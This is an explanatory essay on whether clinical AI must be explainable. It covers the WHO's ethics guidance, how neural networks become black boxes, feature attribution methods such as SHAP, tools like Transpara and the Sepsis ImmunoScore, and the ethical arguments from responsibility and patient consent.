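# Explainability as an ethical requirement for clinical AI: the WHO position, the arguments and the evidence

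## What does it mean to explain a clinical AI system's output?

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and that clinicians use to diagnose, predict, recommend or treat in patient care. Many of these systems give answers without the reasoning behind them. Explainability is the capacity to give people understandable reasons for a system's outputs, and ethicists, regulators and doctors disagree about whether medicine should require it. The World Health Organization (WHO) included it in one of six ethical principles for AI in health, in guidance that the International Telecommunication Union, another United Nations agency, reissued as ITU (2022). In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the ethicist Elisabeth Hildt (2025) describes an unresolved controversy between two camps. One expects explanations to improve decisions and protect patients' autonomy,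 while the other doubts that they are needed for either. She attributes the stalemate partly to a lack of data. It also persists partly because people use "explainability" to mean several different things.

### What a clinician sees

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,427 screening mammograms from Johns Hopkins, where radiologists read with the help of a commercial program called Transpara. For each examination, Transpara gives the radiologist a category (low, intermediate or elevated) based on a score from 1 to 98. It also places up to two marks on each view of the breast, a diamond for calcifications and a circle for a soft-tissue finding.

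The radiologist does not learn which features of the circled tissue raised the score, or how single findings lead to the overall result. In a later version, according to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, the highest regional score goes through a proprietary look-up table. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the company has published only general information about its training data. The "elevated" category also does not show how the likelihood of cancer differs between groups of women. The vendor expects radiologists to find about 17 cancers in every 100 elevated examinations. At Johns Hopkins, the share with cancer was 13.6% among women with no breast surgery or biopsy clip (a small metal marker left in the breast), and only about 5% among women with either.

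The Sepsis ImmunoScore uses measurements instead of images. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction of the body to infection and is hard to recognise early. A doctor who suspects a serious infection can order the score much like a blood test. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the manufacturer, describe it in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*. The score uses up to 22 inputs, including temperature, blood pressure, white cell count and two blood markers of inflammation or infection. The doctor receives a probability of sepsis, one of four risk categories, and a display of the data that most influenced the result. Among 6,027 patient encounters, 8% of those in the lowest category had sepsis within 24 hours, against 84% in the highest. This doctor gets more reasons for the output than the radiologist does,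 but still cannot trace how the inputs produce the score, because the model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of more decision trees than anyone could follow at the bedside.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can help with open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician has to turn unstructured information into possible diagnoses and a plan. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes this from perceptual work, where software flags findings in images. A doctor who consults a language model types in the patient's story and gets back paragraphs of advice, usually with reasons attached. Even with those reasons, the doctor cannot see which parts of the training text shaped the advice, or the computation behind each word. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a review for intensive care doctors, lists the obstacles to explaining such models: their complexity,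 outsiders' limited access to proprietary systems, and the lack of clear benchmarks for judging an explanation.

### Why a neural network is a black box even to its makers

Transpara and the language models are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function *f*:

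output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The first layer takes in the pixels of the mammogram, and each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before. Anyone could do one of these weighted sums by hand, but nobody chooses the weights. Developers start with random weights, run the network on past cases with known answers, and measure the error. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats many times. The training set for Transpara version 1.7 contained more than 200,000 mammograms, including more than 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers.

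Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that works. The model's developers can print the weights and record every intermediate value for a given patient, yet still be unable to state the rule that leads to the score, because no one wrote one. Researchers can match some units with recognisable features, such as an edge or a texture, and they are getting better at it, but they are still far from explaining how all the weights together produced one patient's result. Here, a "black box" is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, even with full access to it.

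The words about full access matter because people can fail to understand a system for more ordinary reasons. Hildt, following the researcher Jenna Burrell, distinguishes between secrecy, a user's lack of specialist knowledge, and the complexity of the model itself. The company behind Transpara could publish its secret look-up table, and a short course could teach a radiologist what a neural network is, but the model would be just as complex. Methods of "explainable AI" address that complexity.

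### The vocabulary

Transparency is openness about a system's purpose, data, testing, limits and use. In its letter authorising the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) requires the manufacturer to summarise the data behind development and validation, give information on patient groups for whom the device may perform differently, and describe situations in which it may not work as expected. A manufacturer could do all of this for a complete black box. Transpara's maker, by contrast, shows clinicians where the suspicious findings lie but is only partly transparent, because it does not disclose the details of the training data.

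*Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Norwegian patients and clinicians, treats explainability as the "why" behind a decision and transparency as openness about "how" the model works. The WHO uses "intelligibility" for the broader aim that developers, users and regulators can understand a system, and treats transparency and explainability as two ways to achieve it.

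Other writers relate these terms differently. Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, treat transparency as the broader concept, which includes explainability, record-keeping, auditing and documentation. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a study of two citizens' juries, some authors use "explainability" to mean an account of how a system uses data, while others mean access to source code, causal understanding, or the chance to contest a decision. The study distinguished full explainability, where one can trace a system's reasoning from start to end, from partial explainability, where one knows which variables matter but not how they matter. Most explanations that vendors and researchers now offer for complex models are partial in this sense.

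An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to see directly how it produces its output. For example, the bedside score qSOFA has three criteria, based on consciousness, breathing rate and blood pressure, and a patient who meets at least two counts as high-risk. Anyone who knows this rule can fully explain a patient's result. Short decision trees and linear regressions are interpretable in the same way.

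A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a second method produces afterwards. One common method, LIME, slightly varies the inputs around a single case, records how the black box's outputs change, and fits a simple model to those outputs. The simple model approximates the black box for cases close to that one. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how closely a post hoc explanation matches what produced the output, and this needs to be tested separately.

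Explanations also differ in scope, with some describing a whole model and others a single output. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* gives both for a model that predicts death in intensive care. Across the whole cohort, the most influential input was the ratio of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) to albumin (a blood protein), which shifted predictions up or down by 0.32 on average. For one patient with a predicted mortality of 0.84, the same ratio accounted for +0.31. A regulator might care about the average across the cohort, but the doctor treating that patient needs the patient's own figure.

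### A worked example of feature attribution

Figures like that +0.31 are feature attributions, post hoc explanations that give each input a share of the prediction. Take an invented patient and a model that predicts the risk of sepsis within a day. The average risk across all patients is 12%. For this patient the attribution gives lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) +15 percentage points, low blood pressure +9, age +4, and antibiotics already given −5:

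12 + 15 + 9 + 4 − 5 = 35

The predicted risk is 35%.

SHAP, the method behind the attributions in both sepsis models above, calculates such shares using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from the average prediction, fills in the patient's actual values one at a time, and records how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order. Lactate might add 12 points while the blood pressure is still unknown, but 18 once the low blood pressure has been filled in. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order (24 for four inputs), which in this case gives lactate 15 points. The shares always add up to the difference between the average prediction and the patient's prediction, here 23 points.

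The clinician learns from this which inputs moved the score, in which direction and how far. If she knows that the patient had a seizure an hour ago, which raises lactate by itself, she has a reason to discount lactate's contribution, which is the largest. If the blood pressure was measured with a loose cuff, she can measure it again.

She does not learn whether any of these things causes the illness. The −5 for antibiotics reflects a pattern in past records, where patients who had already received antibiotics may have differed from the rest in other ways, so it does not mean that a dose would lower a patient's risk by five points. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that the patient would soon die, though the visit did not cause the death.

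She also does not learn whether 35% is the right figure. The shares would still add up if the model were badly wrong. To check the figure, somebody has to follow many patients with predictions near 35% and count how many develop sepsis. Researchers do not always separate explaining a prediction from checking it. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* treats the match between its top-ranked inputs and established sepsis markers as support for the model's clinical validity. *Association of the systemic immune-inflammation index with consciousness disturbance*, a study of 213 patients with clots in the veins of the brain, warns that SHAP and LIME describe the behaviour of a fitted model and do not establish causality, mechanism or clinical validity. The warning is correct. A match with known markers is mildly reassuring, but a model can give weight to all the right inputs and still estimate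 the risk at double what it should be.

### Heat maps and stated reasoning

For images, the usual post hoc explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image said to have mattered most to the output. The reader checks whether the warm colours lie over something medically relevant. But a red patch over the lower left lung shows little more than a location. The system may have responded to a shadow, the edge of a rib or a tube, and the reader has to guess which.

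It is still useful to know where a program found something suspicious. Transpara's circles and diamonds are part of its own detection process, so they are not strictly heat maps, but radiologists can use them in a similar way. Ambinder and colleagues looked at 18 cancers found within a year of a screening mammogram that radiologists had read as clear. Transpara had rated 10 of those mammograms intermediate or elevated, but it had marked the cancer in only 3 of them. In the other 7 it had marked a different part of the breast, so someone who saw only the scores would have credited it with 7 more correct warnings than its marks support.

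Language models produce stated reasoning, the reasons a model writes out before or with its answer. It can read like a colleague's note, explaining that the pain came on suddenly and the blood pressure differs between the arms, so a tear in the aorta is more likely than a heart attack, and a scan should come before any blood thinner. A doctor can check each of those steps against the patient and her own knowledge. However, fluent writing is not evidence of whether the steps played any part in how the model reached its answer.

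### Following the system and overruling it

Much of the hope for explanations concerns how clinicians use a system's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. The FDA lists overreliance as a risk of sepsis software, and 65% of the 129 patients in Dunker and colleagues' survey worried that staff would rely too much on AI.

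People can also rely on a system too little. Hildt describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen of software that monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving reasons. The software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. Yet dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked alone. Nobody has studied why. Hildt suspects that the lack of reasons contributed, but she also mentions poor training and the number of false alarms, and the trial does not show how much each mattered.

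Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires two figures, one for how often doctors follow correct recommendations and one for how often they overrule wrong ones, because a doctor who accepts everything will score perfectly on the first and fail on the second. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* judges clinical explanations by this standard, describing them as useful only when they help people understand when to accept, question or disregard a recommendation.

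### To whom, about what, and for what purpose

Whether a clinical AI system must be explainable involves several questions, including who the explanation is for. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that an endoscopist may need the location of a lesion, a pathologist traceable evidence in the tissue, and a patient a plain account of what the result means and whether it changes the options. Kiseleva and colleagues add developers, who must understand their own system before they can inform anyone else. In practice, developers get most of the attention. Every study included in the systematic review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* aimed its explanations at highly technical readers.

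People also differ over whether to explain one output, the whole model, or the data and testing behind it. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* argues that doctors and patients mostly need to know where the data came from, how they were used, how well the system performs, how uncertain it is and where it may be biased. Nearly all of that is transparency as defined above, and a hospital could provide it without explaining how the model works internally.

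Explanations can also serve different purposes. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* reports three: checking a model for other qualities such as fairness, justifying decisions to colleagues and patients, and discovering something new about disease. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, the purpose depends on who wants the explanation and when. A regulator wants confidence and compliance before anyone uses the system, an accident investigator wants clarity after something has gone wrong, and the person a prediction concerns wants to be able to challenge it when the decision is made.

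People can need very different explanations of the same 35% risk. The attribution may be all the patient's doctor needs to decide whether to repeat the lactate test. It would be almost no use to a regulator who has to judge whether the model is safe for a whole country's hospitals. If the patient wanted to dispute the figure, she would first have to find out how often the model is wrong about people like her.

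## What does the WHO ask for?

The World Health Organization launched *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* on 28 June 2021. The report followed 18 months of consultation with health ministries and with experts in ethics, technology, law and human rights, according to Alzheimer Europe's *WHO launches global report on AI and health* (2021). A group of about 20 outside experts agreed on six principles, one of which is to ensure "transparency, explainability and intelligibility". The other five concern autonomy, well-being and safety, responsibility, equity and sustainability.

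The full text is more cautious about explanation than the principle's name suggests. The principle appears in section 5.3 of the 2022 ITU edition. In sections 6.5 and 9.5, the experts consider good evidence that a system works more important than an explanation of how it works.

### What the principle covers

Section 5.3 begins with the aim of intelligibility, and most of its detail is about transparency. The WHO asks developers to publish or document information before anyone uses the system and to keep it current afterwards. The information should cover the system's assumptions and limitations, its operating protocols, how the data were collected and labelled, and how the model was developed. Auditors must be able to examine the system, including after something has gone wrong.

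In a single paragraph on explainability, the WHO's experts say that AI technologies should be explainable "to the extent possible" and in a way that suits the capacity of the person receiving the explanation. They warn that complex systems may frustrate both the person explaining and the person listening. They also mention a possible trade-off between full explainability and accuracy, but do not settle it there. In the next paragraph, they say without a similar qualification that developers and users should test all algorithms rigorously in the settings where people will use them, and check whether performance differs by race, gender, age and other characteristics.

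"To the extent possible" could be read in two ways. It might mean that developers should explain whatever they can about the system they have built, in which case the maker of a very large neural network could comply while explaining almost nothing. Or it might also apply to the choice of model, so that if a short, readable model would be adequate, the developer needs a reason for building something else. The guidance does not specify which reading is intended. Its mention of a trade-off fits the stricter reading better, because developers can trade accuracy for explainability only if they can still choose the model.

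The executive summary sets out a stronger duty than section 5.3. It leaves out "to the extent possible" and adds medical professionals and patients to the developers, users and regulators who should be able to understand the technology.

### Why the experts put evidence first

Section 6.5 is about machines taking over human judgement. It starts from the fact that machines sometimes do a task better than people. If compelling clinical evidence shows that a system makes a well-defined decision better than a person, leaving the decision to people can harm or kill patients.

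A doctor and an AI system will sometimes disagree. Two doctors can talk a case through, but a doctor cannot reason with an algorithm or persuade it to change its output. If she ignores the system, it has added little, and if she defers to it, she may weaken her own authority and accountability. The experts doubt whether it is fair to ask doctors to act on the output of a black box, and they conclude that AI should be transparent and explainable.

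The experts then qualify that conclusion heavily. They say that putting transparency first whenever it conflicts with accuracy, as some people advocate, goes beyond what may be "possible or even desirable" in medicine, where doctors already use some treatments without knowing how they work. It may matter more to explain how researchers validated the system and whether it is being used under conditions in which it gives reliable results. Clinicians also need to know which data and variables the model uses, who built it and how.

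This passage and a similar one in section 9.5 make sense only if "transparency" means explainability. Section 5.3 defines transparency as publishing information about a system, and a developer can publish its test results without making the model less accurate. Accuracy might suffer only if the developer had to build a model that people could follow. The two passages therefore do not justify a vendor keeping its test results or the origin of its data secret.

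The guidance cites a 2018 paper on trust in computer simulations, by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, for the idea that validation may matter more. The reference just before it, a 2019 paper on black-box medicine by the philosopher Alex John London, supports the comparison with treatments. London and Durán both made the case for validation and both helped to produce the guidance, London as a member of the expert group and Durán as an external reviewer. Organisations often recruit experts whose work they go on to cite, and there is nothing improper in that, but it means these citations are not independent support for the guidance.

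In Section 9.5, the experts apply the same thinking to regulators. They write that understanding how a system reaches its judgements may be valuable, but it "should not take precedence over or replace sound, prospective evidence". Prospective evidence comes from following new patients while clinicians use the system, rather than from running it on old records. The experts want this evidence to come from randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients are treated with the system's help.

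They give two reasons for not insisting on explanations. One is that explanations could encourage people to use a system for purposes it does not suit, because the associations these models find need not be causal. In the earlier sepsis example, a doctor might take the −5 assigned to antibiotics to mean that they lower the risk, and prescribe them for that reason, although nobody had tested the model as a guide to treatment. The other is that a duty to explain every decision could stop developers from using systems that outperform older ones but cannot be explained.

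Two cases elsewhere in the guidance show what testing can reveal. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, developed a program to predict acute kidney failure. It gave two false alarms for every correct one and, according to the guidance, did not improve patients' outcomes. Researchers could learn that ratio only by comparing the alerts with what happened to patients. In the Argentine province of Salta, the government and Microsoft built a system to predict teenage pregnancy, with a claimed accuracy of 86%. Local experts objected that the test data were almost identical to the data used to build the algorithm, so the figure meant little. They could object because they knew how the developers had tested the system, which an explanation of one girl's score would not have shown.

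The experts admit that trials are slow and expensive, and that a result may no longer hold once an algorithm has changed. As AI products become more personalised, researchers may also struggle to find enough similar patients to test them on. Regulators could instead check the developers' data, methods and safeguards before approval and watch the system closely afterwards. The experts doubt that this monitoring would be easy, and it may come too late for people who have no health worker to protect them from bad advice.

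Section 9.5 ends with four recommendations to governments, none of which requires a system to explain its outputs. Regulators should enforce standards for new AI technologies, require openness about certain aspects of them, require evidence from randomised trials, and give developers incentives to deal with safety and human rights concerns.

The guidance is inconsistent about source code. The body of section 9.5 describes reading lines of code as slow and "unlikely to be informative" compared with studying a system's performance. Yet one recommendation lists source code among the things regulators may require, and the annex tells hospitals that it "should be fully disclosed". The sceptical passage is closer to the truth for neural networks, because their behaviour depends more on their trained weights than on their code.

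### What the passages would require of a hospital

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs for detecting sepsis. One uses a short score that any nurse can work out by hand, and it catches 80 of every 100 cases. The other is a black box that catches 86 and raises no more false alarms. In this invented example, both figures come from running the programs on old patient records.

Section 5.3 by itself would favour the short score, unless the hospital had a good reason to give up an explanation that was clearly possible. Catching six more cases in every hundred might be such a reason, but the section gives no method for weighing them.

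Under section 6.5, the hospital should not reject the black box just because nobody can understand how it works. It should ask which patients the developers tested the program on and whether the hospital's own patients are similar. A program tested on adults in intensive care may be unreliable on a children's ward, even if its overall figures are good.

Section 9.5 makes the biggest practical difference. The experts want proof of superiority from prospective trials, and the black box's lead comes from existing data, so neither figure would be enough. There would be no argument for giving up the explanation if the lead disappeared in a trial. If the lead held, the hospital could choose the black box consistently with the WHO's position. Under section 5.4, it would then have to take responsibility for the decisions made with it, even if nobody could explain in detail how the algorithm produces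 its results.

Taken together, the passages require evidence before a system is used and treat explanation as a goal for systems that meet that requirement. This is an interpretation, since no single sentence in the guidance states it, but it makes the three sections consistent.

When a doctor disagrees with a well-tested black box about a patient, she needs to know whether the system is wrong this time, but validation only tells her how often it is right about similar patients. The experts concede that there are no clear rules for deciding who is right. Section 5.1 offers some practical help: clinicians should be able to override a system, and developers can build systems that rank several options instead of giving a single answer. If the system displays the scores, the doctor can at least see whether her own choice came a close second.

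### What should patients be told?

The guidance discusses this mainly in Box 4, a one-page case study titled *Informed consent during clinical care* (2021), by the legal scholars Corrales Compagnucci, Gerke and Minssen. Minssen sat on the expert group, and the other two were external reviewers. Because the three signed the box, it is better read as their advice, published by the WHO, than as a position the whole group worked out.

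In one case, an AI system in a hospital recommends a drug and a dose for a patient, but the physician does not understand how the system reached its recommendation. The case raises the questions of whether she should follow the recommendation, whether she has a moral or legal duty to tell the patient about the system, what she should say, and whether saying too little should make her liable.

The WHO answers the questions about disclosure most fully. It says physicians should be frank from the start that they are using AI and do their best to explain its purpose, how it functions and whether it is explainable. They should also describe what data the system collects, who receives the data and how the hospital protects privacy, and they should disclose weaknesses such as bias. The WHO does not say whether the physician should follow the recommendation or who is liable.

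A doctor could follow this advice while using a complete black box. She would tell the patient that a program had suggested the dose, that neither she nor anyone else could explain how it arrived at that dose, and that she had checked the dose against the patient's weight and kidney function. Knowing this, the patient could ask for a second opinion. The advice to explain how the system "functions" is harder to follow because the physician in the case does not know, though she could describe its inputs and outputs.

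The list does not include error rates or test results, although a high error rate could count as a weakness. The annex to the guidance fills that gap by telling health ministries to ensure that clinicians can explain to patients and their families how a system has been validated. For the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a doctor could tell a patient what share of people in the same risk category turned out to have sepsis. Most patients could use that figure without an explanation of how the model works.

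The experts are more hesitant about disclosure in the text around the box than in the box. They write that hospitals are unlikely to tell patients that AI played a part in a decision, and that there is no precedent for asking patients to consent to the technologies used in diagnosis or treatment. Whether AI should be an exception depends on whether it threatens something that consent exists to protect, such as a patient's autonomy, trust or safety from abuse. But they see a particular risk that patients will feel unable to refuse a treatment because "the computer knows best", or because nobody has given them a reason they could question.

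The WHO is firmer about decisions on who gets scarce treatment, and asks that the people affected have the right to contest them. In one example from its guidance, a medical institution in California distributed COVID-19 vaccines using a rules-based formula, not a black box. The formula gave very few doses to the workers most likely to catch the virus and favoured senior doctors at low risk. Anyone with access to such a formula can see how it treats them, which gives them something specific to object to, although it does not make the allocation fair.

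### Different information for different people

The WHO's 2021 guidance calls for information to be adapted to its audience. Under section 5.3, explanations should match the capacity of the people receiving them, and educational material should suit each population, including marginalised groups. The annex gives separate advice to developers, health ministries, and health-care institutions and providers.

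A companion text on regulation, ITU's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022), was written by a joint ITU and WHO group that included regulators, academics and industry representatives. The group wants developers to document their decisions so that a regulator can trace how they built a system. The table below combines the two texts.

| Who | What they should get | Passage |
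|---|---|---|
| Developers | A system they can understand themselves, and feedback from clinicians on whether it meets patients' needs | ITU ethics edition, 5.3 and A.3 |
| Regulators | Source code, data inputs and analytical approach; results of prospective randomised trials | ITU ethics edition, 9.5 |
| Regulators | A record that lets them trace the development of the system, including departures from the original plan | ITU regulatory edition, 5.1 |
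| Health-care institutions | Source code; the training data, any groups missing from them, and who labelled them; access for independent auditors | ITU ethics edition, A.3.1 |
| Clinicians | The data and variables behind the model, who built it and how, how researchers validated it, and whether the present use falls within tested conditions | ITU ethics edition, 6.5.1 and A.3.3 |
| Patients | The benefits, risks and limits of the system, how researchers validated it, which data trained it, and the chance to refuse it | ITU ethics edition, A.2.2 and A.2.3 |
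| Patients | Whether their physician is using AI, what it is for, whether it is explainable, and its weaknesses | ITU ethics edition, Box 4 |

The table's entries paraphrase the two texts, but grouping them into five audiences is an interpretation. The result could be called "stratified transparency", though the passages used for the table don't contain that phrase or set numbered levels of explanation for different audiences.

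Almost everything in the table concerns transparency, and very little of it explains individual outputs. For example, a clinician who knows a model's variables can see what goes into a sepsis score, but not how much each input added to a particular patient's risk.

Health ministries can ask for more. In the annex, the WHO tells them to decide what kinds of information clinicians need to judge an AI result independently. A ministry that trusts feature attributions could ask for them, while one that finds them misleading could ask for error rates in similar patients instead. Both would be following the WHO's advice, so national rules could differ widely.

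### More checks for riskier systems

The 2021 guidance also adjusts some demands to the level of risk. Low-risk technologies may get lighter checks before approval, and people who are especially vulnerable to bad advice, such as children or those with a mental illness, may need more protection. The companion text on regulation develops this further, and the WHO released its own edition of it on 19 October 2023, according to the transfusion medicine association AABB (2023). In its news release, the WHO warned that AI systems were being deployed rapidly, "sometimes without a full understanding of how they may perform". Explaining a system's reasoning would not necessarily resolve this concern about performance.

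The ITU edition recommends that documentation be proportional to risk. It uses the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's classification, in which risk depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what people use the output for. Class IV is the riskiest.

| Risk class | Which systems belong in it |
|---|---|
| IV | Those that treat or diagnose a critical condition |
| III | Those that guide the next steps in care for a critical condition, or that treat or diagnose a serious one |
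| II | Those that only inform care for a critical condition, guide the next steps for a serious one, or treat or diagnose a non-serious one |
| I | Those that only inform care for a serious condition, or that guide or inform care for a non-serious one |

Sepsis is a critical condition, so a program that diagnosed it would be in class IV. If its output only informed a doctor's plans, the same program would be in class II. The difference depends partly on how doctors use the program. A busy doctor who accepts every score is in effect letting the program make the diagnosis, whatever intended use the manufacturer states.

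The WHO wants developers to consider a system's risk class when they balance accuracy against transparency. It says that when training data are limited, simple models such as regressions and decision trees often perform as well as complex ones or better, and are easier to understand. Deep learning may be more accurate when the data are large and complex, but it may be hard to explain. When the potential for harm is greater, the WHO suggests that the people involved discuss whether a complex model is worth its risks and whether additional validation could make up for its lack of interpretability.

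The passage attaches no level of explanation to any class, even the highest. Instead, higher-risk systems need more documentation, testing and monitoring. Some systems might at first go only to "AI-ready" institutions, which have strict surveillance and a back-up for when the algorithm fails. Under these terms, a class IV black box is acceptable if its makers have tested it thoroughly enough and hospitals monitor it closely.

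The required evidence also varies with risk, which is a change from 2021. The earlier guidance told regulators to require randomised trials, with some leeway for low-risk products. The later text still calls randomised trials the gold standard, but says only that they "could be appropriate" for the riskiest tools or where regulators need the strongest evidence. In other situations, developers can consider testing the system prospectively in real use against a relevant comparator. This weakens the 2021 position, in which the experts seemed to accept a black box without an explanation if a randomised trial had shown that it worked. A moderately risky black box could now reach patients without an explanation or a randomised trial.

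The ITU edition ends with 18 recommendations on documentation, risk management, validation, data quality, privacy and collaboration. They don't include explaining individual outputs. The annex lists explainability among the qualities that people may expect of a trustworthy system. It also suggests that good documentation can help people understand how an algorithm reaches its decisions, which is optimistic for a neural network.

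### Legal force

Neither text is binding. The ITU edition of the ethics guidance is labelled "informative", and mandatory provisions are outside its scope. WHO hopes that governments, companies and others will use the principles as a basis for their own rules. The companion text, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, has even less authority. WHO describes it on its web page as "not intended as guidance, as a regulatory framework or policy". A patient who never received an explanation could not sue a hospital for breaching section 5.3, though she might have a claim under national or European law.

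In January 2024 the WHO issued separate guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in and produce text, images and other kinds of data. It based this guidance on the same six principles.

Governments can give the principles legal effect. The 2021 guidance recommends that they set legal and ethical standards for buying AI and require public and private health-care providers to follow them. A ministry could refuse to pay for any diagnostic system whose maker had not run a prospective trial or disclosed where its training data came from. It could also require explanations in its contracts, but it would have to decide for itself what counted as an explanation and how much accuracy to give up for one.

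## Why might patients and clinicians be owed an explanation?

A ministry making that decision would get conflicting advice from ethicists. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) considered the question from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives, and concluded that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens core values of medical ethics. Most of the philosophical literature does not go that far. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviewed 44 papers on AI-based decision support systems (AI-DSS). Seventeen argued that such systems must either be readable by design or come with post hoc explanations, and 27 argued against a general requirement. Some of the 27 still supported explanations in certain cases, depending on what is at stake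 or what the patient values.

The count shows that the field is divided, but not which side has the better arguments. Supporters of an explainability requirement also give several different reasons for it. Some of these would justify requiring an account of why the system gave a particular patient a particular result, while others would justify requiring only information about the system's purpose and test results.

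### Responsibility

Professional guidance holds clinicians responsible for the decisions they make with the help of AI. According to *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026), this responsibility becomes ethically strained when clinicians have no realistic way to question the output. The worry rests on two premises. The first, set out in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, is that a clinician who gives a diagnosis should be able to describe the reasoning that led to it, or at least reconstruct it afterwards. The second is that a black box hides part of that reasoning. If both are true, a clinician who relies on a black box has to answer for a decision without fully knowing its grounds.

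An explanation matters most when the doctor and the system disagree. *The Deception of Certainty* discusses a problem raised by Grote and Berens, who treat the two as equally competent peers and ask how much weight the doctor should give to the system's diagnosis. Suppose she thinks a breathless patient has heart failure, but the system's diagnosis is pneumonia. As the WHO's experts noted, she cannot talk the case through with the system as she could with a colleague. She gets only a diagnosis and perhaps a confidence score, which is hard to compare with her own confidence because neural networks often produce scores that are too high.

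She also has a personal reason to follow the program. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to its good record, whereas if she wrongly overrules it, she has ignored evidence. A cautious doctor may therefore defer to the program even when her own judgement is better, which is worse for the patient.

The main objection is that doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work, a point made by the WHO experts. Doctors are responsible for choosing a drug or a blood test, so they need to know that it is reliable and suits the patient. On this view, a doctor using a black-box system needs evidence of its performance, and her hospital needs a procedure for when she and the system disagree. Freyer and colleagues report one such procedure, proposed by Kempt and Nagel, in which a second doctor gives an opinion.

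One reply, from Bjerring and Busch in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, is that somebody can usually explain how a blood test works, even if the doctor who ordered it cannot, but nobody can do so for a black box. The difference is real, though it matters more to people who investigate errors than to a doctor on a night shift. Another reply is that a second opinion settles who decides but not who is right. The second doctor cannot see why the program disagreed either, and both doctors may share the blind spot that the hospital bought the program to correct.

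The amount of explanation the argument supports depends on what the doctor has to answer for. To justify using the system at all, she needs to know its purpose and how well it performed on patients like hers. She needs reasons for a particular output only when she has to choose between it and her own judgement. Even then, a few reasons she can check, such as a fever and a raised white cell count, would be more useful to her than a complete account of the model.

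### Consent and shared decisions

Patient autonomy gets less attention than explainability in writing on the ethics of medical AI. Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, sorted 187 papers by main theme and found that 34.8% were mostly about transparency and explainability, and 8.6% about patient autonomy. Bjerring and Busch link explainability to autonomy. They assume, for the sake of argument, that future systems will be more accurate, more reliable and better informed than any doctor. They argue that, other things being equal, doctors would then be obliged to follow these systems, just as a general practitioner follows a specialist's reading of a scan. But good practice also requires doctors to share information with patients and make decisions with them. A doctor who follows a black box cannot tell the patient the reasons for its recommendation,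 so she cannot fully meet both obligations.

In Bjerring and Busch's example, a network gives a patient, Mary, a 92% risk of developing an aggressive breast cancer. When she asks why the risk is so high, her doctor can cite little except the network's accuracy. In a second version, the network rates the removal of both breasts as far more likely to succeed than hormone treatment, which Mary would prefer. The doctor can explain the side effects of each but not why the hormone treatment scored so badly, which they think she needs to know to make an informed choice.

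A recommendation can also contain an unstated value judgement. Suppose a program ranks intensive chemotherapy above a gentler treatment for a 78-year-old man with advanced cancer. Its developers built it to maximise survival, but the screen does not show this. He can expect to live 14 months with the chemotherapy, many of them in hospital or too ill to go out, or 11 months with the gentler treatment, mostly at home. He might well prefer the 11 months, but if his doctor presents the ranking as medically correct, he will probably accept the chemotherapy without realising that the developers put length of life ahead of its quality.

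To avoid this, he needs to be told only that the program ranks treatments by expected survival. An explanation of his own result could easily leave that out. A feature attribution might show that his good kidney function raised the chemotherapy's score by 8 points and his age lowered it by 5, without showing what the score measured. Bjerring and Busch accept that a doctor and patient can discuss values without understanding the model, and can look for another treatment if the recommendation conflicts with those values. Their case for explaining outputs therefore depends on Mary's question about her own figures.

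Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that patients already give valid consent without such answers. In many places, doctors must disclose the risks and benefits of a treatment and its alternatives, but they can prescribe a drug such as lithium without disclosing that nobody knows how it works. He thinks doctors should probably tell patients when a system is opaque and mention any odd results from audits, but he does not think consent requires an explanation of how the system works.

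Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor can still say something useful about a drug whose mechanism is unknown, such as who took part in the trials and how large the effect was. But a black box may depend on hundreds of variables that make no sense together. They imagine one that combines education, distance to work, coffee drinking, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

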